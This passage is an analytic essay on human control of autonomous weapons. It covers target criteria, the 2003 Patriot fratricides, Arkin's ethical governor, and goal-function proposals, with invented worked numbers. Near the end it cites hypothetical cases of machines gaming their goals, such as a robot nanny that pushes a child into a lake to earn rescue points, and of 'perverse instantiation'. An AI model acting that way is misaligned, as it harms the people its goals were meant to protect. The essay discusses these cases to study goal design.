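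Verdiesen labels the technical row of her diagram "Goal of system", the socio-technical row "Behavior of system" and the governance row "Oversight of system". Block 8 is where the technical row meets the time of deployment. The label explains the block's placement, but not what the mechanism would do. Her description is also confusing because it says the machine checks its output against its goals "during development", although block 8 belongs to deployment. If she means development, the remedy is a test before launch.

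The Dutch example for the block is also unclear. Verdiesen writes that most weapons are "fire-and-forget" and have no feedback loop after launch, but she later gives heat-seeking missiles as an example of a weapon that runs its own loop. Both statements can be true if "loop" has two meanings. A fire-and-forget missile can have a loop between its seeker and its fins, but it lacks a loop in which a person sees what the missile is doing and corrects it.

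An extra mechanism in block 8 could do several jobs. One is to guard the goal by comparing the aircraft's current target criteria with the copy the commander approved, and stopping the attack if a fault or an intruder has altered them. This is useful, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the approved criteria. In Verdiesen's example of the three people behind the rock, the software still had exactly the rule its engineers had given it, so this check would have found nothing wrong.

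A more ambitious mechanism could check whether the conditions behind the goal still hold. The planners of the radar mission approved strikes assuming the radars would be away from civilians. A camera could test this assumption just before each attack, which the original input cannot do by itself. This might save the displaced families in the field, since the planners would only have to foresee that people might be near a radar, not that there would be a camp.

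A radar has a crew, so there are always people near it. If the aircraft holds its fire whenever it detects anyone, it may never attack, but if it ignores a few people beside the lorry, it may ignore a family. Someone has to decide how many people, and how close, should stop an attack, and how to tell a crew from civilians, then put those rules in a form a computer can use. The extra check lets the aircraft respond to events after launch, but people still choose that response before launch.

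Finally, the mechanism could accept a new goal or an order to stop from someone on the ground. People could then correct the weapon in flight, but the control would come from the person in block 5, through the equipment in block 8.

### Can a machine fill a gap in what people can do?

The socio-technical gap concerns people's ability to control particular actions. Equipment can restore some of that ability by showing an operator what the aircraft has found and giving the operator enough time to refuse. A mechanism that makes the decision itself may prevent the same bad strike, perhaps more quickly than a tired operator would, but it still leaves people unable to intervene.

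*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2022) lists three separate kinds of control: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment in which people use it, and control through human–machine interaction during use. This supports distinguishing automatic checks, which belong with the parameters, from human–machine interaction. Adding an automatic check may reduce how much interaction a mission needs, but the check is not itself interaction.

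Whether this matters depends on why people should be in control. Verdiesen describes three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human operator. Operators should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, bear criminal responsibility if its use breaks the law, and ensure that decisions about people's lives are not left to machines. A mechanism in block 8 could take on much of the fail-safe role. It could also record why the aircraft fired or held back, which would help a court establish what happened. But a court cannot put the mechanism on trial, and adding another machine decision does not answer the objection to machines making decisions about life and death.

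Someone who shares Wood's view would reply that people can fill the last two roles before launch, so block 5 can stay empty if blocks 4 and 7 are good enough, and a check in block 8 is helpful but not necessary. Over the inhabited square, however, the planners would accept responsibility for a judgement about crews and families that they had to make without seeing either. A technical check can make that judgement less dangerous, but if the radio link fails, the decision to launch is still the last one a person can make about a particular strike.

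## Target criteria, limits and fixed rules set before launch

The oldest way to control a weapon's goal is to set limits before launch on what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Swedish peace research institute, traces this method to the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab built the first automatic air-defence system. By 2017, at least 89 countries had such systems, which still worked on the same principle. A radar measures an object's path and speed, and a computer compares them with limits that people have set.

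### Weapon control status and operating limits

The broadest setting is weapon control status, which an air-defence commander declares for a particular area and period. The US Army's *FM 3-01*, a 2020 manual on air and missile defence, defines three statuses. Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or on orders from a proper higher authority. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

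A crew may therefore fire on an aircraft it cannot identify under weapons free, but not under weapons tight. Commanders can set a different status for each type of target or block of airspace, for example weapons free against ballistic missiles and weapons tight against aeroplanes. The protection that weapons tight gives depends on the definition of "hostile". The manual's examples include aircraft that begin an attack, appear to be in an attack posture or fail to send a friendly identification code. An automatic weapon needs a numerical definition of "attack posture" because it cannot use judgement as a crew can.

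The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles at close range, fires only at objects that are getting closer, will hit the ship if they stay on their predicted path, and are moving at a speed between two limits, which operators can adjust by hand. These criteria do not establish what the object is. SIPRI notes that such guns rarely have identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for the right reply. Even IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transmitter.

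A weapon that searches for targets needs more settings. A Harpy's crew gives it a route and a search area, and the weapon switches on its radar seeker only when it reaches that area. It may also carry rules about which radars to attack first. If it cannot find those, it moves on to secondary targets, which the crew must approve without knowing whether the weapon will turn to them.

Norway's Naval Strike Missile identifies targets by comparing what its infrared sensor detects with outlines and three-dimensional heat models that operators make from photographs of ships. Operators also set the zones where it may fly and attack, its altitude, its direction of approach and a minimum flight time, and they can change all of this to suit different rules of engagement. Kongsberg, the missile's maker, estimates that the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero.

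The main limits, which drafts in the United Nations talks also name, look like this for two real weapons and the invented mission:

| Limit | Phalanx | Harpy | Radar mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Objects heading for the ship within a range of speeds | Radar signals, in an order of priority | Radar signals of listed types |
| Where | Close to the ship | A preset search area | A square of 20 km by 20 km |
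| How long | While the crew leaves it switched on | Up to nine hours in the latest version | Two hours |
| How many attacks | Until it runs out of ammunition or someone stops it | One, which destroys the weapon | Whatever cap the planners choose |

These limits can partly make up for one another. Boulanin and colleagues advise users of a long-running weapon to narrow its target criteria and its search area. Users can also control the surroundings, for example by closing a stretch of sea to civilian ships, or by fencing off land and putting up warning signs. A navy can do this in its own waters, but the commander of the radar mission cannot fence off land that the enemy holds.

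Designers have been loosening these limits. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* that older defensive weapons mostly stayed in one place, near their operators, and had fixed target descriptions. Newer weapons, it reports, cover larger areas for longer, and their target descriptions may be more complex or open to change.

Some armed forces have doubted that settings fixed before launch give enough control over such weapons. The United States spent years developing LOCAAS, a loitering munition that would have attacked without human approval, and then cancelled it. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI reports that the US Air Force was also reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. In 2017 SIPRI identified only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets entirely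 by themselves, all of them Israeli.

### Criteria as a stand-in for the goal

IAI advertises the Harpy as a way to create "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace". The seeker's signal matching is only a proxy for that goal. As in the radar mission, the seeker cannot find radars whose crews have switched them off.

Makers can respond by widening the criteria. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), a brochure for a smaller weapon, describes a seeker that combines a radar detector with a daylight and infrared camera, so it can also strike targets that are not transmitting. The brochure advertises automatic attacks on "stationary and moving targets of all types". A radar crew can no longer escape by switching off its radar, but the software now has to tell a silent radar lorry from every other lorry, and far more things look like a lorry than transmit like an air-defence radar.

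Suppose the aircraft in the radar mission has such a camera. In the square are 5 radars and 400 other objects that it will examine, mostly lorries, buses and farm machines. Its recogniser, the software that decides whether an object meets the target criteria, finds 90 per cent of the radars and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. On average:

radars flagged = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

other objects flagged = 0.01 × 400 = 4

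share of flagged objects that are wrong = 4 ÷ (4.5 + 4) ≈ 47 per cent

The recogniser is right about 99 per cent of ordinary objects, yet nearly half of the things it flags are not radars, because there are eighty times as many ordinary objects as radars. To foresee this, someone would need an estimate of how many buses and tractors are in the square, as well as the test results of 90 per cent and 1 per cent.

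Planners can improve the result by changing the settings. The stricter match in this table is as invented as the original figures.

| Settings | Radars flagged | Other objects flagged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 4 | 47% |
| Smaller area, with all 5 radars but only 100 other objects | 4.5 | 1 | 18% |
| Stricter match, which finds 70% of radars and wrongly flags 0.1% of other objects | 3.5 | 0.4 | 10% |
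| Both changes | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3% |

A smaller area helps a lot if intelligence staff know roughly where the radars are. With the stricter match, the aircraft misses one more radar on average, and that radar may help shoot down a pilot the next day. If the planners cap attacks at two and the aircraft strikes flagged objects in no particular order, it will hit about one wrong object on average instead of four, though each strike is still just as likely to be wrong.

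The averages also don't show that recognisers tend to repeat their mistakes. One that mistakes a certain model of combine harvester for a radar may flag every harvester of that model in the square, and tests at a site without that model would not reveal the error.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Target criteria that were too broad contributed to the deaths of two British airmen in the Iraq war. The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, was used mainly against ballistic missiles during the war, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

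According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. This made the criteria "very broad", and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the programmers should have used much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

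Several other safeguards also failed. The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

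The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, which is a fair reading of the inquiry. But most of the causes lay in what people had set up beforehand: the criteria, the identification codes, the rules of engagement and the routes that aircraft flew home. The crew complied with their rules of engagement. A stricter weapon control status might not have saved the Tornado, since even "weapons hold", as the US Army now defines it, allows a unit to fire in self-defence. That exception depends on correctly recognising an attack, which the criteria failed to do.

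People decided to fire the Patriot, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon. But they relied so heavily on the computer's classification that its criteria largely determined their decision.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined this incident and two others. In one, a Patriot battery shot down another coalition aircraft that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing one person. In the other, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they took for an enemy missile site. The last case is relevant to the radar mission because a weapon that hunts radars may come across those of its own side.

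The board's figures show the recogniser problem on a much larger scale. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board concluded that even a very unlikely failure could lead to deaths. The two wrong engagements amount to about 0.005 per cent of the 41,000 flights, but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements the board describes.

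Wide criteria also helped the Patriot stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine engagements of them successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq and Kuwait was full of friendly aircraft, so the board recommended giving operators more control. The tighter criteria that the British inquiry called for would have dealt with the problem earlier, before a crew had one minute to decide whether the computer was wrong.

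### Fixed rules and the ethical governor

Target criteria define what a weapon may attack. A fixed rule is a limit that the weapon may not break, however much breaking it would serve the goal. If the limit were instead a penalty in a goal function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, a large enough gain could outweigh it. The simplest fixed rule is a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be. Planners write the list before launch, and the weapon has to check it before each attack.

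Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known system for applying fixed rules to an autonomous weapon's attacks, with funding from the US Army. He called it the ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin drew on deontic logic, a logic of prohibitions, obligations and permissions.

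In the radar mission, a governor of this type would work as follows.

1. **Proposed action.** The aircraft's control software identifies a radar lorry and proposes to strike it.
2. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the square" and "the target is within 300 metres of a mapped building". It also checks that the identification is certain enough, using a threshold that people chose for the mission.
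3. **Prohibitions.** It tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, it refuses the strike.
4. **Obligations.** It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as "destroy air-defence radars". If there is none, it refuses.
5. **Harm.** It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that destroys the target with the least expected damage. If the damage would still be too great for a target of that importance, it refuses.
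6. **Permission or refusal.** It lets the strike go ahead, or blocks it and reports which rule was responsible.

The fourth step makes holding fire the default. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the obligation to attack has to come from a person, so the absence of a prohibition is never enough. Rules from the laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission, while the rules of engagement for one mission go into a short-term store. Each rule has a plain-language description and a record of where it came from, so that an operator can see why the governor blocked an attack.

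Arkin's team built a prototype and described two tests with a simulated drone. They made the control software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent one. In the first test, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because of a rule prohibiting strikes near cultural landmarks.

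In the second test, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. No rule prohibited every attack, and an order required attacks on convoys. The governor rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, then found one that would spare both buildings. It permitted the strike, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

These tests are good evidence that the logic works when its inputs are right, but they give no evidence that the inputs would be right. The team assumed that sensors could tell legitimate targets from others, made up the weapons data, and gave the drone a map showing the cemetery and the hospital. The recogniser calculation shows how much depends on the first of these assumptions. If the aircraft mistakes a combine harvester for a radar, the governor will apply its rules correctly but treat the harvester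 as a radar.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion prototype, the "responsibility advisor", that advises people about their responsibility before a mission. The prototype also includes an override that lets an operator stop the robot.

### Proving that a rule holds

Engineers use a similar arrangement, called "run-time assurance", in other machines. A small, simple program monitors a complicated one and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. American F-16 fighters, for instance, have a system that takes over the controls if the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

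The main advantage is that engineers can often formally verify a small program, which means proving mathematically that it obeys a rule for every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal proofs are rarely practical for a large system that has learned its behaviour from examples, but a verified monitor around that system will block any strike at a position outside the square, whatever the system proposes.

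A proof that the software obeys a rule does not show that the aircraft's calculated position is correct or that the rule itself is right. If the enemy sends false satellite signals, the aircraft may strike a village outside the square even though its software obeys the rule. In Verdiesen's example of the three people behind a rock, engineers could have proved that the software averaged the confidence scores correctly, even though it should not have averaged them.

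Some of the most important limits are also hard to monitor. It is easy to calculate whether a position is inside a square, but identifying a radar requires recognition, and a monitor that uses the same camera and software would repeat the same errors. A separate test might help, such as requiring a matching radio signal as well as a matching picture, but the aircraft would then miss the silent radars it needed the camera to find.

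### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders use an "advance control directive" to choose the rules loaded into a weapon and take responsibility for them. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. A commander would likewise authorise a weapon's actions in advance, with expert advice and without the pressure of battle.

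Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned with operations that are hard for people to monitor. Some machines, such as those that fire at incoming missiles, act too fast for anyone to follow. Others, such as underwater drones on long patrols, do so little for so long that a supervisor's mind wanders. Swarms do too many things at once. She suggests simulations in which users would slow a fast system down until they could examine each decision, and speed a slow one up until they could see a pattern in its behaviour. They would also work with the system during development, training and exercises before anyone signed a directive.

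The planners of the radar mission could simulate the two-hour search many times, in ten minutes each, with the radars and traffic in different places. They might find that the aircraft often strikes just as a lorry enters a town, and change the rules. The signed directive would then serve as a contract against which investigators could judge what the aircraft did.

The medical comparison has weak points. Patients make choices about their own bodies, but the people who live near a radar have not agreed to anything. A doctor can also ask whether the patient had this situation in mind, while the aircraft simply applies its settings. Devitt says that people are morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee, so a commander's signature would do little to establish responsibility if the simulations had left out the kind of event that went wrong. She offers a method for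 writing such directives and leaves the specific legal requirements and limits to others.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Critics of all these methods point out that no one can write a rule for every situation. Boulanin and colleagues add that a soldier who surrenders gains legal protection at once but may look exactly the same to a sensor. They conclude that technical target criteria alone cannot prevent unlawful attacks, and that the risk is greatest for targets that are hard to describe technically.

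One reply is that rules do not need to predict events if they limit the weapon's behaviour tightly enough. In an exchange with readers about weapons that learn, the contributor to the ICRC's blog who regards software as a form of human control says that developers must constrain what such a weapon can learn. He leaves open whether they would have to anticipate every change in its behaviour or only keep it within acceptable limits. Keeping it within limits is much more realistic. A rule against strikes outside the square protects everyone outside it, whatever happens there, but not the displaced families in a field inside it.

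The safety of people inside the area depends heavily on how the rules treat missing information. Arkin's prohibition on strikes near cultural landmarks applies only if the governor has evidence of a landmark. If a cemetery is missing from the map and the sensors do not recognise it, the strike may go ahead. Planners could instead allow the aircraft to strike only when it has positive evidence that the surroundings are clear. It would then usually not strike in an unforeseen situation.

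This is the choice between weapons free and weapons tight, applied to bystanders instead of aircraft. The stricter rule would give the families in the field a real chance of survival, but smoke, darkness or trees would often prevent an attack on a genuine radar. A commander who expects to lose several crews to the radars may not accept that.

### Rules that conflict

Another objection is that rules can contradict each other. Prohibitions on attacking never conflict with one another, because a weapon can obey all of them by holding its fire. An order to attack can conflict with a prohibition, and in that case Arkin's governor always follows the prohibition. This works well for the radar mission, where the worst result of holding fire is usually that a radar survives.

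Holding fire can be much worse for a ship under attack. If a rule forbids the ship's gun from firing towards an airliner's route and a missile approaches from that direction, the crew may die because the gun obeys the rule. A weapon in the air also cannot just do nothing. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target. If the radar aircraft must do the same after two hours and is above a town at that moment, the rule that ends its mission conflicts with the rule that protects buildings.

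Planners can settle such conflicts with an order of priority. For example, they might program the aircraft to leave the town first and to keep enough fuel to do so. They have to notice a conflict before they can settle it, and formal methods can help with this too. Software can search a set of rules for situations in which the weapon could not follow them all. However, it will find only conflicts between things that the rules mention, so if they leave out fuel, the search will not show that the aircraft may run out.

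### Proportionality as a lookup table

Proportionality is the hardest duty to write as a rule. In Arkin's prototype, people rated a target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table set how much collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) the governor would allow for each rating.

| Military necessity | Greatest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
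| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The team stressed that the values were hypothetical, but any table like this contains moral judgements. The simulated mission had a rating of 2, which permits only low collateral damage. The governor still allowed a possible death in the taxi, so somebody must have decided that such a death counts as low collateral damage. At the top rating, the table sets no limit on collateral damage, whereas the law forbids excessive harm however important the target is.

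A fixed rating can also go out of date. Destroying a radar may be very valuable an hour before the country's own aircraft are due to fly past it, but nearly worthless once the commander cancels the flight. The commander would then have to reassess the strike, but the autonomous aircraft would keep using the old rating.

Better software would not remove the difficulty. In 2018 the French researchers Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier built a formal tool that evaluates possible decisions under three ethical theories and explains the results. They found that the main challenge was translating philosophical definitions from ordinary language into concepts a programmer can use.

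The most convincing reply is that the aircraft doesn't need to weigh anything. The commander could decide in advance that no radar in the square justifies a strike likely to harm a civilian, which corresponds to the lowest rating in Arkin's table. The aircraft would then only have to detect civilians and hold its fire if it finds any. The commander would still judge proportionality, and the aircraft would not have to make a moral calculation that it cannot make, but it may still make mistakes in detecting civilians.

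## Goals written as a mathematical function

Fixed rules work poorly when nobody foresaw the situation or when an order conflicts with a prohibition. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute that works for the country's Ministry of Defence, propose giving the machine values to weigh against one another. Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018), in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, argued that there are too many combinations of circumstances and actions for written procedures to cover. They wanted people to supply a goal function that scores every possible outcome instead.

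Elands, Huizing and colleagues (2019) developed the idea for military missions. They want a machine to make the decision that qualified people would make in the same situation, given enough time and information. Their simplest example is a self-driving car whose goal function gives separate weights to travel time, comfort, the environment and road safety. The car uses those weights to choose its route and driving style, so the same function can produce different routes in light and heavy traffic.

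They also think a goal function would correct two weaknesses in how armed forces work now. Officers often have to interpret rules of engagement under time pressure, and staff tend to measure effort, such as the number of flights or bombs dropped, rather than effects. Anyone who writes a goal function has to state how much each effect contributes to the mission.

### From parliament to the machine

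The proposal uses two goal functions. The legislature writes an ethical goal function, which includes the laws of war and should suit almost any military operation. When the government approves a mission, it works with the military authorities to set the strategic goals and rules of engagement. The commander then writes a mission goal function that complies with these and with the ethical function. If no ethical function exists and time is short, the commander may also write the ethical part, and the legislature can evaluate those choices.

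The machine estimates the current situation, predicts how each course of action might change it, and scores the predicted outcomes. It explains the best-scoring course to the commander, who approves or vetoes it. The commander can also ask what the machine would do in imagined situations. During the mission, the machine reports how well it is doing, and the commander or an operator can abort the mission if the machine performs badly or malfunctions.

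If the commander approves each strike, this is no longer an autonomous weapon. If the commander approves only a plan for searching the whole square, it still is, because the aircraft in the radar mission will apply the functions to each lorry without further approval, including any it finds beside a block of flats.

### Scoring three choices

Take again the radar lorry beside the flats. The aircraft can strike now, wait for the lorry to move and risk losing it, or break off. An invented goal function for this decision is:

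score = 10 × chance of destroying the radar − w × expected civilian deaths

Expected deaths are the average number of deaths over many repetitions, so a 10 per cent risk of three deaths counts as 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The weight w is the number of points the function subtracts for each death.

| Choice | Chance of success | Risk to civilians | Expected deaths | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
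| Strike now | 0.9 | 10% risk of 3 deaths | 0.3 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 2% risk of 1 death | 0.02 | 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 | 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 |
| Break off | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 10 the aircraft strikes now, and at w = 20 it waits. The choice flips where the first two scores are equal:

9 − 0.3w = 6 − 0.02w, so w = 3 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 10.7

A weight of 10 means that one civilian death cancels out the gain from one destroyed radar. If the people who set w value a life at slightly more than one radar, the aircraft waits. Breaking off scores better than waiting only if they value a life at more than thirty radars (w above 300).

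The aircraft's choice depends only on the ratio between the two weights. Suppose the legislature sets w at 20, but the commander values this radar at 20 points instead of 10. Striking now then scores 18 − 6 = 12 and waiting scores 12 − 0.4 = 11.6, so the aircraft strikes now after all. A legislature that wants its weight to have any effect must therefore also limit the values that commanders can give to targets.

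The predictions matter as much as the weight w. At w = 20, if the software estimates the risk of three deaths at 5 per cent when it is really 10, striking now appears to score 9 − 3 = 6 and beats waiting. An error of five percentage points by the engineers can therefore cancel a doubling of the value that the legislature places on civilian lives.

### Worst cases and red lines

The calculation above uses averages. Elands and colleagues also mention judging each course of action by its worst possible result. At w = 10, the worst result of striking now is that the aircraft misses the radar and kills three people, which scores −30. The worst result of waiting is a miss and one death, which scores −10. Breaking off scores 0, so it is the best choice by this method.

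This method ignores probability, so the aircraft would break off even if the risk of a death were one in a million. But averaging can hide the risk of a catastrophe, since a 0.1 per cent risk of 300 deaths counts as 0.3 expected deaths, the same as a 10 per cent risk of three. The choice between the two methods is more than a technical detail, because in this example it decides whether the aircraft attacks at all. The legislature should make that choice along with the choice of w.

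Elands and colleagues also suggest combining the function with fixed rules by programming some limits, such as the rules of engagement, as a "red line". The machine may then have to reject the highest-scoring course, but they expect people to trust it more and understand its behaviour more quickly. For example, a cap of 0.1 expected deaths per strike rules out striking now (0.3 expected deaths) but permits waiting (0.02). The aircraft waits even at w = 10, and the commander cannot change that by raising the value of the radar.

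This is probably the best version of the proposal. The rule blocks the worst choices, much as Arkin's governor does, and the function ranks whatever remains. But someone still has to choose the limit of 0.1, and the software still has to predict the deaths. A cap on each strike also does not limit total deaths. Ten strikes with 0.09 expected deaths each would all pass, and together they would kill 0.9 people on average.

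### Separating "what" from "how"

In many machines, programmers write the goal into the same code that works out how to reach it. Elands and colleagues object that the manufacturer then chooses the goal in practice, and customers may find it hard to change later. They want to separate the goal function (the "what") from the software that looks for the best-scoring course of action (the "how"). The legislature could then raise w from 10 to 20 without anyone rewriting the flight software, and engineers could improve that software without changing w. The machine must never be able to change the goal function.

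The separation also makes it possible to publish the ethical function, so that courts, allies and campaign groups can examine the values in it. That would be better than a threshold that nobody outside the factory knows about. But publication would also help an enemy, who could use the cap on expected deaths to work out how close to the flats to park a radar.

Aliman, Kester and colleagues call this separation "orthogonality-based disentanglement". The name recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently in any possible agent. Aliman and Kester (2022) explain in *Moral programming* that they need only the much weaker assumption that engineers can build at least one kind of machine in which the two are separate, such as planning software that uses a goal function.

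Not every machine is built this way. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online essay, accepts that the separation is complete in a planner with one component that predicts, one that scores and one that searches for plans. But it points out that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, do not always have such distinct parts. Engineers may have to retrain the whole system to change w, and it may learn a goal other than the one they specified.

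Even in a planner, the engineers' implementation choices determine part of the goal. The function counts civilian deaths, but the engineers' software determines who is classed as a civilian and how far ahead deaths are predicted. If it predicts only deaths from the explosion, patients who die because their hospital loses power don't affect the score, whatever the value of w.

Elands and colleagues divide responsibility along the same lines. In the radar mission, their scheme would work roughly like this:

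| Error | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The ethical function gives civilian deaths too little weight | The legislature |
| The mission function conflicts with the ethical function or the rules of engagement | The commander |
| The aircraft does not follow its functions properly | The manufacturer, which must test it before deployment |
| Someone overrides the aircraft without good reason | The person who overrides it |

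After an unlawful attack, a court would use the functions and the machine's explanations to trace the error to the person responsible. Responsibility would be clearer than it is now, when so many people contribute to an attack that it can be hard to say who caused the result. But if w is barely high enough and the software slightly underestimates the risk, neither alone explains the deaths. The military authorities also supply the scenarios for the manufacturer's tests, so they share the blame if none of those scenarios includes a block of flats. A legislature mainly answers to its voters, who do not include the people in the flats.

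### Scoring the action as well as the result

The function in the example scores only the result of the machine's action. This is written U(s′), where U is the score, often called utility, and s′ is the situation after the machine acts. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) argues that an ethical function must score the result together with the situation before the machine acts, s, and the action, a. This is written U(s, a, s′).

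Suppose the aircraft hits the radar and flying fragments kill two passengers on a passing bus. Now suppose instead that it bombs the bus to block the road, killing two passengers, and then hits the radar lorry stuck behind it. Both attacks end with a destroyed radar, a wrecked bus and two dead passengers, so U(s′) gives them the same score. But in the second case the aircraft has deliberately attacked civilians, which the duty of distinction forbids. The situation before the attack can matter too. A strike that kills a soldier who was fighting may leave exactly the same scene as one that kills a soldier who had already surrendered.

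Aliman and Kester base their case on psychological research in which people judge an act more harshly the more they see it as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. People therefore consider who acted and how, as well as what happened. Because these judgements differ between people and change over time, the full version of the function also includes the person judging and the date.

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) adds a safety argument about "perverse instantiation", in which a machine reaches its stated goal in a way that would horrify the people who set it. A machine told to make everyone happy might kill everyone, because nobody would then be unhappy. A better definition of happiness would not solve this, since the machine could still secretly kill people until only a few contented survivors remained.

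Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, give a similar example. A robot nanny scores 0.5 when a child has been rescued from a lake and −0.2 when the child is in the water. If the robot adds up its scores, it gains 0.3 by pushing the child in and pulling the child out. They conclude that the score must cover the whole sequence of events and include the robot's responsibility for them. They also found that several ways of combining scores over a sequence lack some desirable properties.

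The state s′ can include a record of the past, such as "the aircraft deliberately bombed a bus", so the notation matters less than the information it contains. U(s, a, s′) can represent the facts that distinguish the two attacks, but somebody still has to assign a penalty to bombing the bus, and a high enough value for destroying a radar could outweigh that penalty. A fixed rule against attacking civilians would be simpler and safer.

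The richer function is also much harder to write. With 100 possible situations and 10 actions, U(s′) needs 100 scores, while U(s, a, s′) could need up to 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000. Aliman and Kester accept that people can only approximate such a function, because nobody can evaluate every possible future. Elands and colleagues nevertheless adopted this approach for the mission goal function, which gives a value to each change in the world, not just to a desired end state.

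### Who may put a price on a life?

Many people will find it repugnant for a legislature to vote on how many radars a civilian is worth. The best reply is that commanders already make such judgements without stating them. A commander who knows the risks in the table and orders an immediate strike acts as if w were below 10.7. Proportionality also requires commanders to compare civilian harm with military advantage. The designers of software that estimates collateral damage already choose which information counts. If someone has to make these choices, there is a good case for an elected body making them openly.

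The objection is stronger against the formula. With w at 20, a target worth 1,000 points would justify up to 50 expected deaths. The law sets no such ratio between a target's value and deaths. It requires a judgement about each attack, which a legislature that fixes w years in advance cannot make. The legislature can set a minimum level of protection, which the commander must raise when circumstances require.

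Aliman and Kester suggest combining the preferences of a whole society. In their 2019 formula, each person divides a total weight of 1 among the factors they care about, and the function adds up everyone's weights. Here is an invented vote, simplified to two factors:

| Voter | Protecting civilians | Destroying the radar |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.7 |
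| Total | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Protecting civilians therefore counts one and a half times as much as destroying the radar. The voters need to agree only on which factors may count, how to add them up and how to check the result, not on the weights. Aliman and Kester would also let experts, for example from the legislature, stand in for the public.

The method works less well for people who reject the trade altogether. If the first voter thinks no radar is worth a civilian life, they can put their whole weight on civilians, but the totals move only to 1.9 and 1.1. Aliman and Kester allow legal rules to limit the function, so this voter would have to campaign for such a rule. The people in the flats have no vote at all. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, list citizens in a mission area among the groups they hope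 to involve, but a country seems unlikely to consult the residents of enemy territory during a war.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses probabilities and utilities to define blame, but concedes that people would not agree on which ones a reasonable person should use. It adds that even if they did, choosing the highest expected utility might not be the right way to decide.

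### What the formula leaves out

In the example, breaking off scores 0, although a surviving radar may help to shoot down the country's own aircraft the next day. If the formula subtracts 5 points when the radar survives, the aircraft in the radar mission strikes now at any w below about 16, instead of only below 10.7. The original formula also gives no weight to injuries, homes or the water supply.

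Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, say that people must assess every risk of unintended harm and give it a value. When a new risk appears, they must extend the function if they can. If the function does not cover the situation, a human operator has to take over.

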